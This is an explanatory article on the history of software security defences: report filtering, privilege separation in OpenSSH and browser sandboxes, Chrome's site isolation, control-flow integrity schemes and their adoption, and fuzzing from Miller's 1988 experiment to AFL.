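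Precision, the share of the remaining reports that are correct, can be a misleading measure of such a filter because it also depends on how many of the original reports were real. Suppose a model removes 90% of false alarms and mistakenly removes 10% of real errors. From the team's 1,000 reports, 700 of them real, it would keep 630 real errors and 30 false alarms, for a precision of about 95%. If only 100 of the 1,000 were real, the same model would keep 90 real errors and 90 false alarms, for a precision of 50%. Precision measured on one collection of reports may therefore be a poor guide to precision on a team's own.

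In the first case, the filter also discards 70 real errors. The team would probably never notice the missing errors but would quickly notice 300 false alarms, which gives a vendor a reason to filter too aggressively.

Even measuring how well the filter works is difficult, because someone has to know which reports are correct. Lin and colleagues cite a comparison in which analyzers' results often differed from labels that people had checked, so a model that learns to match an analyzer's results may copy its mistakes. They add that the usual accuracy measures leave out how long people spend sorting the reports and how long a fix takes.

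A model could also confirm a report by writing an input that triggers the error. The developer could then reproduce the crash, as with fuzzing, instead of following the analyzer's reasoning. SEC-bench, one of the benchmarks in the survey, tests whether AI agents can produce such inputs. If a model fails to produce one, the report may still be correct.

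## Privilege separation and browser sandboxes, 2002–2021

Static analyzers and tests find only some errors before release. Privilege separation assumes that an attacker will eventually exploit one of the rest. Developers split the program so that the part handling untrusted input runs with almost no rights, and a smaller trusted part carries out the few operations that need more. An attacker who takes over the exposed part still has to get past the trusted one. Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) justified this design on the grounds that perfect code is almost impossible in a project as large as a browser.

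### OpenSSH in two parts

OpenSSH, from the OpenBSD project, lets people log in to a computer over the Internet. For each connection, its server used to start a process that kept superuser rights, meaning full control of the machine, until the connection ended. The process needed those rights to check passwords, sign messages with the server's secret key and open terminals. One exploitable error in the code that reads network packets could therefore give a stranger full control.

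Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, described a version that divides the work:

1. For each connection, the server starts a monitor with superuser rights and a child process without them. The child switches to an otherwise unused account and can see only an empty directory.
2. The child handles all network traffic and sends the monitor a request when it needs a privileged operation. To prove the server's identity, for example, it asks for a signature. The monitor returns the signature but never the secret key.
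3. The monitor accepts only requests that make sense at that stage of the login. At first there are two, and the child may make each of them once. If the child requests anything else, the monitor shuts down.
4. After a successful login, the child has to take on the user's identity, but Unix lets only the superuser switch accounts. The child therefore passes its encryption keys and other data to the monitor and exits. The monitor starts a new child under the user's account, which continues the session.
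5. The new child has the user's rights and no others. It still needs the monitor for a few operations, such as opening a terminal.

Step 4 was the hardest to build. OpenSSH's compression library, zlib, relies on everything it has already sent, so the new child process could not start compression from scratch. The team solved this by keeping zlib's state in memory that the processes share.

After the split, 25% of OpenSSH's own code still ran with superuser rights, or 32% with libraries included. Provos and colleagues therefore estimated that two thirds of future errors would give an attacker no special rights, assuming that errors are spread evenly through the code. Errors probably aren't spread evenly, so past vulnerabilities are better evidence. The paper discusses five that had given attackers superuser rights, three of them without a login, and the split would have contained all five.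 Some were discovered only after the team had built the new version. One was in the zlib library, so an audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have found it.

An attacker who controls the child can still use up the machine's resources, open network connections from it, or look for errors in the monitor and the operating system. But adding the protection required changing only about 950 of 44,000 lines of code and writing about 3,000 new ones. Logins did not become measurably slower (0.777 seconds, compared with 0.775 before) because little data passes between the two processes.

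OpenSSH turned privilege separation on by default and later made it mandatory. A few other servers had similar designs, including the Postfix mail system and a mail server by Solar Designer. Most existing programs did not adopt privilege separation. Kilpatrick (2003) offered *Privman*, a library for splitting such programs, and complained that the available solutions were "neither achieving acceptance nor having sufficient impact".

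### Chromium's sandbox

Most browsers of the time ran as a single process with all the user's rights, so an error in an image decoder could let a website read the user's files or install malware. Internet Explorer 7's protected mode on Windows Vista kept the browser from writing to the user's files, but a hijacked browser could still read them.

Google released Chrome in September 2008, together with Chromium, the open-source browser it is based on. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes how Chromium divides its work between two kinds of process. Renderer processes, roughly one per tab, interpret pages, run their JavaScript and decode images. A privileged browser process manages windows, saved passwords, files and the network.

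Windows checks a process's security token whenever the process tries to open a file or another protected object. Chromium gives each renderer a token that fails almost every check. The renderer can't draw on the screen either, so it produces an image of the page for the browser process to display. To upload a file, the user picks it in a window that belongs to the browser process, which records the choice. A hijacked renderer can then upload that file but no others.

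Barth and colleagues reviewed the vulnerabilities that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008. Of the 54 that let an attacker run code, 38 (70%) were in parts that Chromium runs in its sandbox, and 11 were in parts that belong to its browser process. In 8 of these 11, the browser had passed unchecked values to the operating system. More sandboxing would not have helped with those 8, because a browser has to call the operating system. The count covers other browsers' errors, and Barth and colleagues call it an imperfect measure, but it suggests that they put the boundary between the sandbox and the browser process in a sensible place.

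### What compatibility ruled out

Researchers had already designed browsers with stronger separation. Barth and colleagues compared them with Chromium and found that each failed to support parts of the existing web. They had designed Chromium, so they were not neutral, but the missing features they reported are specific enough to check.

| Design | What it separated | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
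| SubOS, 2001 | Every page with a different address | Many sites whose pages work together |
| DarpaBrowser, 2002 | A renderer that could only follow links written in the page | Sites that use JavaScript to open pages |
| Tahoma, 2006 | Each site, in its own virtual machine | Easy file uploads and some communication between sites; site owners also had to opt in |
| OP, 2008 | Each page, with further processes for JavaScript and the network | Uploads, downloads and scripts that work across frames, so Gmail would have failed |

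Chromium instead gave up some protection to stay compatible with existing sites. It did not isolate websites from one another, so an attacker who took over a renderer could read the user's cookies for every site. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with the user's full rights because they were built to use the camera and write files. An experimental option sandboxed them but could make them unstable. Chromium passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests, and its developers checked the 500 most popular sites by hand to fix what didn't work.

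### One process per site

By the 2010s, people kept much of what they wanted to protect in web accounts rather than on their own disks. A malicious page could embed another site's page in an iframe, and both would run in the same renderer. If the attacker then exploited a bug in the renderer, the sandbox protected the user's files but not the data in the other site's page. Between 2014 and 2018, Chrome's developers received reports of 94 bugs that let one site read another's pages.

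*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome came to give every site its own renderer processes. The browser process records which site each renderer belongs to and refuses its requests for any other site's cookies, passwords or stored data.

Compatibility also limited this design. Research browsers had isolated origins, so mail.example.com and shop.example.com would run in separate processes. But up to 13.4% of page loads used an old feature that lets such subdomains interact directly. Chrome therefore isolates sites, treating everything under example.com as one site.

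Iframes required the most work because browsers had not been built to run one page's frames in separate processes. When all the frames were in one process, the find-in-page function could search them in order. With site isolation, the browser process has to request results from several renderers and combine them, without revealing to one site whether the word appears on another. Printing, screen readers and developer tools needed similar changes. The project took five years and about 350 contributors, who added or changed some 450,000 lines of code.

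Even when sites run in separate processes, a malicious page can request another site's private data as though it were an image. Chrome therefore keeps certain types of file, such as HTML pages, out of other sites' processes. Many websites label their files incorrectly, and Chrome would have blocked 20% of responses if it had relied on the labels alone. It also checks whether the beginning of the file matches the label, and lets the file through if the check is inconclusive. This reduced the share of responses blocked to under 1%, and users would never notice most of those.

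The team compared equal groups of Chrome users on Windows in October 2018. The median number of renderers rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each was smaller because the same pages were spread over more processes. Total memory use rose by 9–13%. Pages started to appear at most 2.25% later, although going back to a recent page could take 28% longer. Tests of individual pages had shown a much larger increase in memory use, up to 89% for a site that needed ten processes. The increase was smaller for real users because they have several tabs open, and iframes from the same site can share a process.

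### Spectre

In January 2018, researchers published the Spectre attack. A modern processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. Spectre causes wrong predictions that make the processor read secret data. These reads leave traces in the processor's cache that an attacker can detect by timing memory accesses.

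JavaScript on a web page could use Spectre to read anything in its renderer's memory, even if the browser had no bugs. The attack relies on precise timing, so browser vendors first made the clocks available to JavaScript less precise, but attackers could build other clocks or amplify the signal. Vendors also changed their JavaScript compilers to block dangerous speculative execution by the processor, which slowed some programs by up to 15% and could not cover every variant. Site isolation avoids both problems by keeping other sites' data out of the process where the attack runs.

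Chrome 67 enabled site isolation by default for all sites on desktop computers in mid-2018. According to Reis and colleagues, the Chrome team accepted the extra memory use because the new attacks were so severe and the alternatives had such drawbacks. With site isolation in place, the team removed the compiler changes and restored the precise clocks, which recovered some of the performance lost to the quick fixes.

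Google had been working on site isolation for years before Spectre, and in 2017 it had used the new iframe code to isolate browser extensions. Much of the urgency came from Spectre, but if Chrome's developers had started in January 2018, they would have had nothing comparable to enable that summer.

Phones have less memory, so Chrome on Android got a more limited form of Site Isolation. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* says that version 77 enabled it on Android for sites that users log into. On all devices, images and video from other sites still enter a page's renderer. Attacks that cross process boundaries, such as some forms of Meltdown, need separate fixes in the operating system or hardware.

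Mozilla began rolling out site isolation in Firefox in May 2021, three years after Chrome, and gave Spectre as the reason. Mozilla engineer Anny Gakhokidze, quoted by The Hacker News (2021), argued that only the operating system's separation of processes could provide the protection needed.

### Why old programs were harder to split

Chrome had a sandbox from its first release, before anyone depended on the browser. Its designers treated the rendering engine as a black box and put the boundary around it, so they could leave most of the engine's code unchanged. Firefox already had users, and its add-ons relied on the whole browser running in one process. It did not finish moving pages into separate processes until around 2017. By the time Google tried to isolate sites from one another, Chrome was an old product too, and the new boundary ran through the rendering engine.

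Age is only part of the explanation. OpenSSH was an existing program, yet its developers had to change only 2% of its lines. It performed few privileged operations, and most of them could be handled as a simple request and answer. In a browser, almost every feature that dealt with frames relied on direct access to all of them. The amount of work seems to depend mainly on how many such dependencies the new boundary breaks, and older programs have usually had more time to accumulate them.

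### RLBox in Firefox

Firefox uses dozens of outside libraries to decode images, sound, video and fonts. These libraries run inside the renderer, so site isolation doesn't protect a page from a malicious video that it displays. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020), in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, put an old video bug back into Chrome and showed that a video on a Google-hosted page could still trigger it with site isolation on.

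Their framework, RLBox, confines each library to its own block of memory. The rest of the renderer must check what the library returns before using it. For example, Firefox's JPEG library can pass the renderer a number of input bytes to skip. If the renderer doesn't check the number, a hijacked library can send it past the end of the buffer. RLBox uses C++'s type system to mark every value from the library as untrusted, and the program won't compile until the developer adds the checks.

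Converting a library took a little over two days on average and added about 180 lines of code. The hardest part was writing the checks, because the developer has to know which values are valid. With six libraries converted, pages loaded 3% more slowly and peak memory use rose by 25%, though only while the browser was decoding content. The overhead was larger in the Apache web server, where throughput fell by 27% when Narayan and colleagues sandboxed a text-formatting library using the same method.

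By 2020 Firefox was using RLBox in production for one font library, and Mozilla was converting others. It probably helped that two Mozilla employees co-wrote the RLBox paper and that developers could convert one library at a time. Google had built a similar prototype in 2013 to confine zlib in Chrome, but it lacked features needed for compatibility and speed, and Google never published it.

### Why finer compartments stayed rare

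Capsicum, which researchers at Cambridge and Google presented in 2010, offers another way to restrict parts of a program. Once a process enters Capsicum's restricted mode, it can't open files by name and can use only the files and connections it already holds. FreeBSD has included Capsicum since 2012 and uses it in some of its own tools, but it never became part of mainline Linux. Although the mechanism is simple, developers have to reorganize each program that opens files as it runs, so that it opens them all in advance or gets them from a more privileged helper.

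*SoK: Software Compartmentalization* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn et al., 2024) reviewed 211 research efforts and 61 mainstream systems to find out why dividing a program into compartments is still uncommon. Developers had mostly split the mainstream systems by hand and isolated the parts with old, heavyweight mechanisms such as operating-system processes. Researchers had produced faster hardware mechanisms and tools that split programs automatically, but few production systems used them.

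One reason is that a developer has to decide where to split the program, express the split in code and enforce it while the program runs, and nearly all the research covers only one or two of these tasks. Many papers concentrate on how quickly a program can switch between compartments, but slow switching is only one of the drawbacks of splitting a program.

Tools that split programs automatically can trace which code uses which data, but they can't easily tell which data is secret or which requests are legitimate. If they get this wrong, a hijacked compartment can send a request that looks valid and make a trusted compartment misuse its privileges. OpenSSH's developers avoided this problem by deciding by hand which requests the monitor should accept at each stage of a login. RLBox automates much of the routine work, but developers still have to write the checks.

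Cryptographic keys seem ideal candidates for a compartment because they are small, valuable and used by little code. In more than a dozen papers, researchers have proposed isolating them, but Lefeuvre and colleagues found no leading cryptography library that had adopted a workable version.

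## Control-flow integrity, 2005–2026

Control-flow integrity (CFI) checks where a program is about to jump to try to prevent an attacker from taking over the process, whereas a sandbox limits the damage after a takeover. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) proposed the idea and described a prototype for Windows. Two of the four researchers worked at Microsoft Research, but Microsoft did not ship a form of CFI until November 2014.

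### Labels and checks

Most jumps have a fixed destination written into the program's code, which an attacker can't change as long as the code is read-only. The danger comes from indirect jumps, where the program looks up the destination as it runs, usually in memory. Returns and calls through function pointers work this way. C++ programs make many indirect calls because they look up an object's functions in a table.

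A CFI tool works out which destinations each indirect jump could reach if the program behaved as written. It then puts a label, such as a 32-bit number, at each destination and a check before each indirect jump. The check stops the program if the destination doesn't have the expected label.

Abadi and colleagues assumed an attacker who can change anything in the program's data memory at any time. Unlike random canaries, the labels don't have to be secret, because an attacker who knows a label still can't write it into read-only code or execute data that contains it. CFI therefore needs non-executable memory, which Windows had added only a year earlier.

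The team examined well-known exploits by hand, including those used by the Blaster and Slammer worms. They concluded that CFI would have stopped all of them except Nimda and a few similar attacks. These exceptions used inputs such as malformed web addresses to make a program start a command shell through its normal code.

### How three functions end up with one label

Suppose a program has three functions that each take a string. `save` writes it to a file, `show` prints it and `run` executes it as a shell command. Indirect call A may reach `save` or `show`, and indirect call B may reach `show` or `run`.

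If each check compares a single label, `save` and `show` need the same label for call A to work. For call B to work, `show` and `run` need the same label too. All three functions then share one label, and call A can reach `run`. An attacker who overwrites A's function pointer and controls the string can execute any command without failing the check.

Abadi and colleagues knew about this problem and suggested placing several labels at some destinations, or making two copies of a function like `show` so that each call has its own. Their prototype, which worked on compiled programs without source code, was much less precise. It let every indirect call reach any function whose address the program used as a value. They argued that even this gave significant protection, because an attacker could no longer jump into the middle of a function.

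Labels restrict returns too loosely. A program may call a string-copying function from hundreds of places, and a label lets the function return to any of them, although only one is correct at a given moment. Abadi and colleagues therefore proposed combining labels with a shadow stack, a protected second copy of the return addresses.

### Overhead and shared libraries

On a set of processor-heavy benchmarks, the prototype slowed programs by 16% on average, with a range from nothing to 45%. Programs grew by about 8%, and rewriting each one took about 10 seconds. With a shadow stack, the average slowdown was 21%, according to the survey by Szekeres and colleagues.

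These figures exceed the survey's 10% limit, but Szekeres and colleagues blamed the lack of adoption mainly on the shared-library problem described earlier. A sorting library, for example, calls a comparison function supplied by the program that uses it, and that program may not exist when the developer compiles the library. CFI worked well for operating-system kernels and hypervisors (software that runs several operating systems on one machine) because their developers link all the code together in advance.

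### Control Flow Guard

Microsoft's version, Control Flow Guard, avoided the library problem by giving up precise destinations. It shipped in an update to Windows 8.1 and in Windows 10. *On the Effectiveness of Control-Flow Integrity in Practice* (Becker, Hollick and Classen, 2024) explains how it works. The compiler adds to each program or library a list of the functions that other code may call indirectly. When Windows loads the file, it marks those functions in a bitmap, which has two bits for every 16 bytes of address space. Before an indirect call, the program looks up the destination in the bitmap.

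Windows combines the lists as it loads the files, so no one has to analyze a program and its libraries together. But every indirect call can reach any function on any list. In the example, both A and B could reach `run`, along with thousands of functions in Windows' own libraries. Control Flow Guard is about as precise as the 2005 prototype for calls, but it doesn't check returns.

Petri, a trade site for IT professionals, attributed Control Flow Guard's weakness to concessions Microsoft made for performance and compatibility with older applications. Petri also reported that it had stopped some attacks on previously unknown flaws in Windows 10.

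### Were coarse checks worth having?

In 2014 and 2015, academic researchers showed that attackers could defeat coarse forms of CFI. If returns may go to any instruction that follows a call, attackers can still reach enough useful code to build an attack. If calls may go to the start of any function, attackers can chain whole functions instead of short gadgets. In C++ programs, attackers can also create fake objects whose tables point to real functions, to make the program call those functions in an order they choose. More precise checks block some of these attacks, but others can succeed using only jumps that the policy allows.

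Defenders of coarse CFI replied that it was still worth having if it made attacks harder. An attacker who could once use any fragment of code now has to find suitable functions and a way to control their arguments. This argument is reasonable but hard to test. Researchers usually measure how many destinations a check removes, and Becker and colleagues object that this ignores how useful the remaining ones are. If an attacker needs only `run`, a check that removes 99% of destinations but still allows `run` does little good.

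Microsoft seems to have lost some confidence in Control Flow Guard. In 2018 it removed the defense from its bug bounty program, which pays researchers for reporting security flaws, according to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Control-flow integrity*.

### Matching function types

Google developed a more precise version. In 2014, Tice, Roeder and colleagues added CFI for indirect calls to two production compilers. Their paper, *Enforcing Forward-Edge Control-Flow Integrity in GCC & LLVM*, describes earlier implementations as research prototypes. Úlfar Erlingsson, who had worked on the 2005 proposal at Microsoft, was a co-author. GCC's standard build leaves the feature out, so using it requires rebuilding the compiler. People came to use the version in Clang, which is part of the LLVM project.

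Clang groups functions by type. A pointer declared for functions that take a string and return nothing can only call functions of that type. This doesn't separate `save`, `show` and `run`, which all have the same type, but it does keep call A from reaching a function that takes two numbers. When Becker and colleagues extracted the groups from Android phones, most had only one member, so an attacker had no other function to redirect the call to, but a few were much larger.

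The type check has several drawbacks for developers:

- It needs link-time optimization, in which the compiler processes all of a program's files together at the end. This takes much more memory and processor time during the build.
- Clang's developers found that it could make Chromium up to 15% larger.
- C programmers sometimes call a function through a pointer of a slightly different type. This often works in practice, but CFI treats it as an attack and crashes the program.
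- Calls to hand-written assembly code can also fail the check, so developers have to keep a list of exceptions.

Android began using CFI for some programs in 2017, and for calls between libraries and in its kernel in 2018. *Twenty years later* (Houy and Bartel, 2024) reports that Android's developers had to extend and patch Clang's CFI implementation before programs would run without crashing.

To check calls between libraries, each protected library includes a function that tests whether an address in that library has the right type. The calling program finds this function through a table of loaded libraries. If a library has no such function, the program allows the call because it has no way to check the destination. This keeps old libraries working, but it also lets an attacker redirect any call between libraries to any instruction in an unprotected library. Becker and colleagues found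 that every protected program on the phones they examined depended on at least one unprotected library. Android's standard C library, which is large and contains a lot of code useful to attackers, was never protected.

### The Linux kernel

The mainline Linux kernel has supported Clang's CFI since version 5.13, released in 2021. Kernel developers compile most of the kernel's code together, so the library problem is smaller. But the scheme needs Clang, and most Linux distributions use GCC. In September 2023, none of the four major distributions that Becker and colleagues examined (Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and Arch) enabled it by default.

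In 2023, Linux 6.2 added FineIBT, a faster scheme for Intel processors that can restrict indirect calls to marked locations. Because the processor ensures that each indirect call lands on a marked location, the kernel can check the function's type after the jump instead of reading a label from memory before it. An equivalent for ordinary programs would require changes to how they call shared libraries.

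### The finer version Microsoft dropped

Microsoft also tried to match function types with eXtended Flow Guard (XFG), which it presented at a conference in Shanghai in 2019. According to isopenbsdsecu.re, the design was inspired by RAP, a type-based CFI scheme that PaX's developers had used privately since at least 2012 and made public in 2015.

With XFG, the compiler computes a 64-bit number mainly from each function's type and places it in front of the function. The calling code supplies the number it expects, and Windows compares the two. Because the number is stored with the function, calls between libraries need no extra lookup. If the numbers differ, Windows falls back on the old bitmap and may still allow the call if the destination has only Control Flow Guard, so older libraries continue to work.

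OffSec's *eXtended Flow Guard Under The Microscope* (2021) found XFG in preview versions of Windows but not in the upcoming release. Two years later, XFG was still only in preview versions, though Microsoft had compiled 86% of one preview's program and library files with it. Becker and colleagues also found that XFG gave valid numbers to some dangerous functions that Microsoft had marked as off limits to indirect calls, so a call of the right type could reach them.

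In *Out of Control*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Connor McGarr listed the recent deprecation of XFG among the limitations of Windows' defenses. It is unclear why Microsoft dropped it. Compatibility problems seem an unlikely reason, at least for Windows' own files, since most of them already had the protection. Developers outside Microsoft would still have had to recompile their programs to use it, and Microsoft may have decided that the extra precision wasn't worth the continued work.

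### Shadow stacks in software

A shadow stack is more precise than any label for returns because it records the one correct return address. Szekeres and colleagues built a simple version that slowed programs by 5% on average and 12% at most. But it did not protect the shadow stack from being overwritten, so an attacker who could write anywhere in memory could change both copies of a return address. An earlier system made the shadow stack read-only between updates, which slowed programs by a factor of ten.

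Designers tried hiding the shadow stack at a random address instead, but an information leak can reveal its location. Intel processors also had a timing problem, because their call instruction writes the return address to the ordinary stack and the program then has to copy it to the shadow stack. Another thread can change the address before the program copies it. Clang's developers removed their shadow stack for 64-bit Intel processors for this reason. Microsoft tested a software shadow stack called Return Flow Guard and found that it had the same timing problem and was vulnerable to leaks.

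On 64-bit Arm processors, a call puts the return address in a register, so the timing problem does not arise. Clang kept its shadow stack for these processors, and Android supports it. The design must reserve one register to hold the shadow stack's location. Burow, Zhang and Payer recommended such a register in *Shining Light on Shadow Stacks* (2019) because it keeps the overhead low, but acknowledged that it makes the design less compatible with existing code.

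### Intel and Arm add hardware checks

In 2005 Abadi and colleagues suggested new processor instructions for labels and checks, but thought it unrealistic to expect them soon. Intel published a specification for its Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) in 2016 and began selling processors with it in 2020. CET has two parts, a shadow stack and a check on indirect calls and jumps.

CET's shadow stack is in memory that ordinary write instructions can't change. The processor's call instruction writes the return address to both the regular stack and the shadow stack, and its return instruction compares the two copies. Most existing programs can use the shadow stack without being recompiled.

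Some programs leave several functions at once, which can make the shadow stack disagree with the ordinary stack. When a C++ program throws an exception, it may abandon ten functions and continue in an earlier one. The ordinary stack shrinks by ten entries, but the shadow stack still holds all ten return addresses. Unless the exception-handling code removes them too, the next return will fail the comparison and crash a correct program.

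Windows and Linux therefore made the shadow stack opt-in, as Windows had done with DEP and ASLR, and use it only for programs marked as compatible. Microsoft's development tools supported it from 2019, before the processors were on sale. Linux did not support it for ordinary programs until version 6.6, in October 2023, seven years after Intel's specification. By then, the four Linux distributions were already compiling programs for CET, although their kernels could not yet use it for those programs.

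CET's other part, indirect branch tracking, requires every indirect call or jump to land on a special instruction. This resembles the 2005 design with a single label for the whole program. Arm's equivalent, branch target identification, distinguishes between places that accept calls, jumps or both. Arm announced it in 2018 and Linux supported it in 2020, but Becker and colleagues left it out of their statistics because they found its instructions so rarely on Android phones. Arm also has pointer authentication, which can protect return addresses without a shadow stack.

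Both hardware checks on calls are less precise than Clang's software check. But they are faster, and FineIBT shows that software can add the missing precision.

When Control Flow Guard came out, nothing on a Windows machine had more privileges than the kernel, so an attacker who could write to kernel memory could also have changed the data the checks relied on. According to McGarr, Microsoft could implement CFI and CET robustly in the kernel only once Windows had a more privileged hypervisor to protect that data.

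### How much software has it

Houy and Bartel built a tool that recognizes Clang's CFI in compiled programs. On Google's phones, the share of files with checks on indirect calls rose from about 2.7% to 7% with Android 10 in 2019, then to 20% a year later and 28.7% with Android 13 in 2022. In Debian and Ubuntu, the share stayed below 1%.

*Paper Notes* (2025), a blog post about the study, objects that the tool isn't as general as the study claims and considers only Clang's CFI on 64-bit Arm processors. The Android figures are more reliable than that criticism might suggest, because Becker and colleagues reached similar results with a different method. They examined more than 77,000 files from 33 versions of Android and counted programs, libraries and kernel modules separately. These are the shares with Clang's CFI on five phones:

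| Phone | Programs | Libraries | Kernel modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 7 | 7% | 17% | 100% |
| Samsung Galaxy S22 | 7% | 12% | 100% |
| Xiaomi 13 | 48% | 65% | 100% |
| Oppo Reno 8 5G | 6% | 8% | 0% |
| Vivo V25 | 6% | 7% | 0% |

Across the three columns for the Pixel 7, about 29% of files had CFI, almost exactly Houy and Bartel's figure. Much of the apparent progress on Google's phones therefore comes from the kernel, while most other files remain unprotected. Becker and colleagues found that coverage of programs and libraries in the basic version of Android had stopped growing. The two studies' results conflict on shadow stacks, which Houy and Bartel found in almost 32% of files on an Android 13 phone, but Becker and colleagues found almost nowhere outside the kernel.

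Xiaomi's figures show that a manufacturer can protect far more of a phone than Google does. Even GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, had no higher coverage than Google's own software.

On the preview version of Windows, by contrast, only 2.6% of program and library files had neither Control Flow Guard nor XFG. Microsoft compiles Windows with its own compiler and can turn on an option for almost everything at once. It had also chosen a check that almost any program could pass. Houy and Bartel point out that in Linux distributions, the developers of each program largely decide whether to enable CFI.

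Those developers get little help. In *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity*, Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues (2025) wrote that nobody had given developers directions for applying CFI to real software. *CFIghter* (2025) presents a tool that automates this work and was tested on four projects. In her dissertation, Houy concludes that the difficulty of adopting CFI has limited its effectiveness more than any lack of mechanisms has.

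Researchers have proposed many other CFI schemes, most of which nobody uses. Becker and colleagues found that some need special hardware or intrusive changes to programs, some are too slow, and many are unmaintained. They identified two research designs that reached production compilers and systems: Google's CFI for GCC and LLVM, and FineIBT. Both teams had direct ties to industry, which may explain why they did the extra work of turning their prototypes into patches that LLVM and the Linux kernel would accept.

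## Fuzzing, 1988–2026

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and records those that make it crash or hang, so that developers can fix the errors responsible. Developers do this before release, so fuzzing leaves the released program alone, whereas control-flow integrity changes the compiled program and works best when its libraries change too. Fuzzing began as a student project in 1988, and the first reviewers thought it was hardly research.

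### A thunderstorm in Wisconsin

Unix's developers already knew that odd input could crash their programs. One of them, Douglas McIlroy, recalled in an exchange with McVoy (2022) that Dennis Ritchie once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in the system's main directory. Many crashed, and nobody bothered to fix them.

On a stormy night in autumn 1988, Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin logged in to his office computer from home over a telephone line. The storm added stray characters to what he typed, and he was surprised that they crashed common programs. He offered the problem as a project in his graduate course. Three teams tried it, and only the team of Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So succeeded, according to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter Miller co-wrote.

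In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) tested 88 utilities on several versions of Unix by feeding them random characters. They wrote a program called fuzz to produce the characters, and another to pass them to programs such as text editors, which expect a terminal. Between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung, depending on the version. The team didn't check whether a program's output was correct, so the tests were easy to automate. They traced the crashes to their causes, one of which was the same careless use of `gets` that let the Morris worm into fingerd in November 1988.

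The first journal's reviewers were hostile, and one suggested that Miller leave computer science. The paper had too few equations by the standards of software-testing research at the time. The editor of *Communications of the ACM* found more open-minded reviewers and published it in December 1990. In 2022 the paper won the Jean-Claude Laprie Award for launching the field (IFIP Working Group 10.4, *Miller, Fredriksen, and So win the 2022 Jean-Claude Laprie Award*, 2022).

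### The same tests in 1995 and 2020

*Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski et al., 1995) repeated the tests five years after the first study was published. On each of seven commercial versions of Unix, 15–43% of the utilities failed, with an average of 23%, compared with 9% on Linux and 6% for the free GNU utilities. The three commercial systems tested in both studies had improved, but many of the bugs reported in 1990 remained, even though the team's tools were public.

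Miller's team suggested that large companies were slow to respond to bug reports. Customers sent reports to an anonymous address and could wait a year for a fix, while GNU's users usually wrote to a named programmer, who answered.

Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, reported that in 2020 the original method still caused failures in 12% of utilities on Linux, 16% on macOS and 19% on FreeBSD. Earlier rates were lower, at 9% for Linux in 1995 and 7% for macOS in 2006, but those tests used files of up to 100 kilobytes, compared with about 100 megabytes in 2020. Three of the nine Linux failures in 2020 needed more than 100 kilobytes, and without them the Linux rate would have been 8%. So the Linux utilities were probably no less reliable than in 1995, but they were not much more reliable either, despite 25 years of free fuzzing tools.

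### Keeping the inputs that reach new code

Purely random input seldom gets past a program's first checks. Coverage-guided fuzzers get further by watching which parts of the program run:

1. The developer compiles the program with extra instructions that record which code runs, and supplies a few starting inputs, or seeds.
2. The fuzzer picks a seed and changes it at random, for instance by replacing a byte.
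3. The fuzzer runs the program on the changed input.
4. If the program crashes or hangs, the fuzzer saves the input for the developer. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds. Otherwise it discards the input.
5. The fuzzer returns to step 2, often for days.

Suppose a program crashes only if its input begins with FUZZ, and checks one letter at a time:

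```c
if (s[0] == 'F')
    if (s[1] == 'U')
        if (s[2] == 'Z')
            if (s[3] == 'Z')
                crash();
```

A blind fuzzer has to get all four bytes right at once, which takes about 4.3 billion (256⁴) attempts on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer might start from `aaaa` and replace one byte at a time. Its chance of choosing the first position and the letter F is 1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1,024. When it does, the program reaches the second check for the first time, so the fuzzer keeps `Faaa` as a new seed. If it always continues from its newest seed, each further letter also takes 1,024 attempts on average, so all four take about 4,096. At 1,000 runs a second, that is about four seconds instead of 50 days. The fuzzer can work byte by byte because each correct byte has a visible effect, which is also why an attacker can guess a stack canary that way.

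This method can also work on real file formats. In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Michal Zalewski gave his fuzzer a text file containing only "hello" and a program that expects JPEG images. The program rejected the file at its first two bytes. The fuzzer eventually produced real JPEGs by keeping each change that got further into the program.

### SAGE and AFL

Coverage helps much less if the program reads the four letters as a single number and compares them in one step, because a partly correct guess then reaches no new code. Microsoft's SAGE, which Patrice Godefroid, Michael Levin and David Molnar presented in 2008, handles such cases. It traces a run of the program and records every condition the input met or failed. It then reverses one condition and uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, to compute an input that will take the other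 path. In the example, the solver would return FUZZ directly.

SAGE's developers reported that it found about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7, although it usually ran after the other fuzzers. But Microsoft kept it in-house, and a fuzzer that follows a program's logic so closely is slow and difficult to build. No fuzzer in common use works this way, according to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing*.

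Most people used american fuzzy lop (AFL), which Zalewski began at Google in 2013. In AFL++'s *Historical Notes*, he traces the idea mainly to Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher who in 2007 used coverage to choose the best test files from a large collection. Zalewski's earlier fuzzer, Bunny, also tried to work out how each part of the input affected the program. It needed adjusting for about every second program and found little more than cruder tools did.

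He therefore made AFL fast and simple. If a method is ten times as likely to find a bug in each run but takes a hundred times as long, he argued, its users "are getting a bad deal". Users could leave most of AFL's three settings alone. In AFL++'s *Technical Details*, he described AFL as a collection of hacks that had worked in practice, with no single theory behind it.

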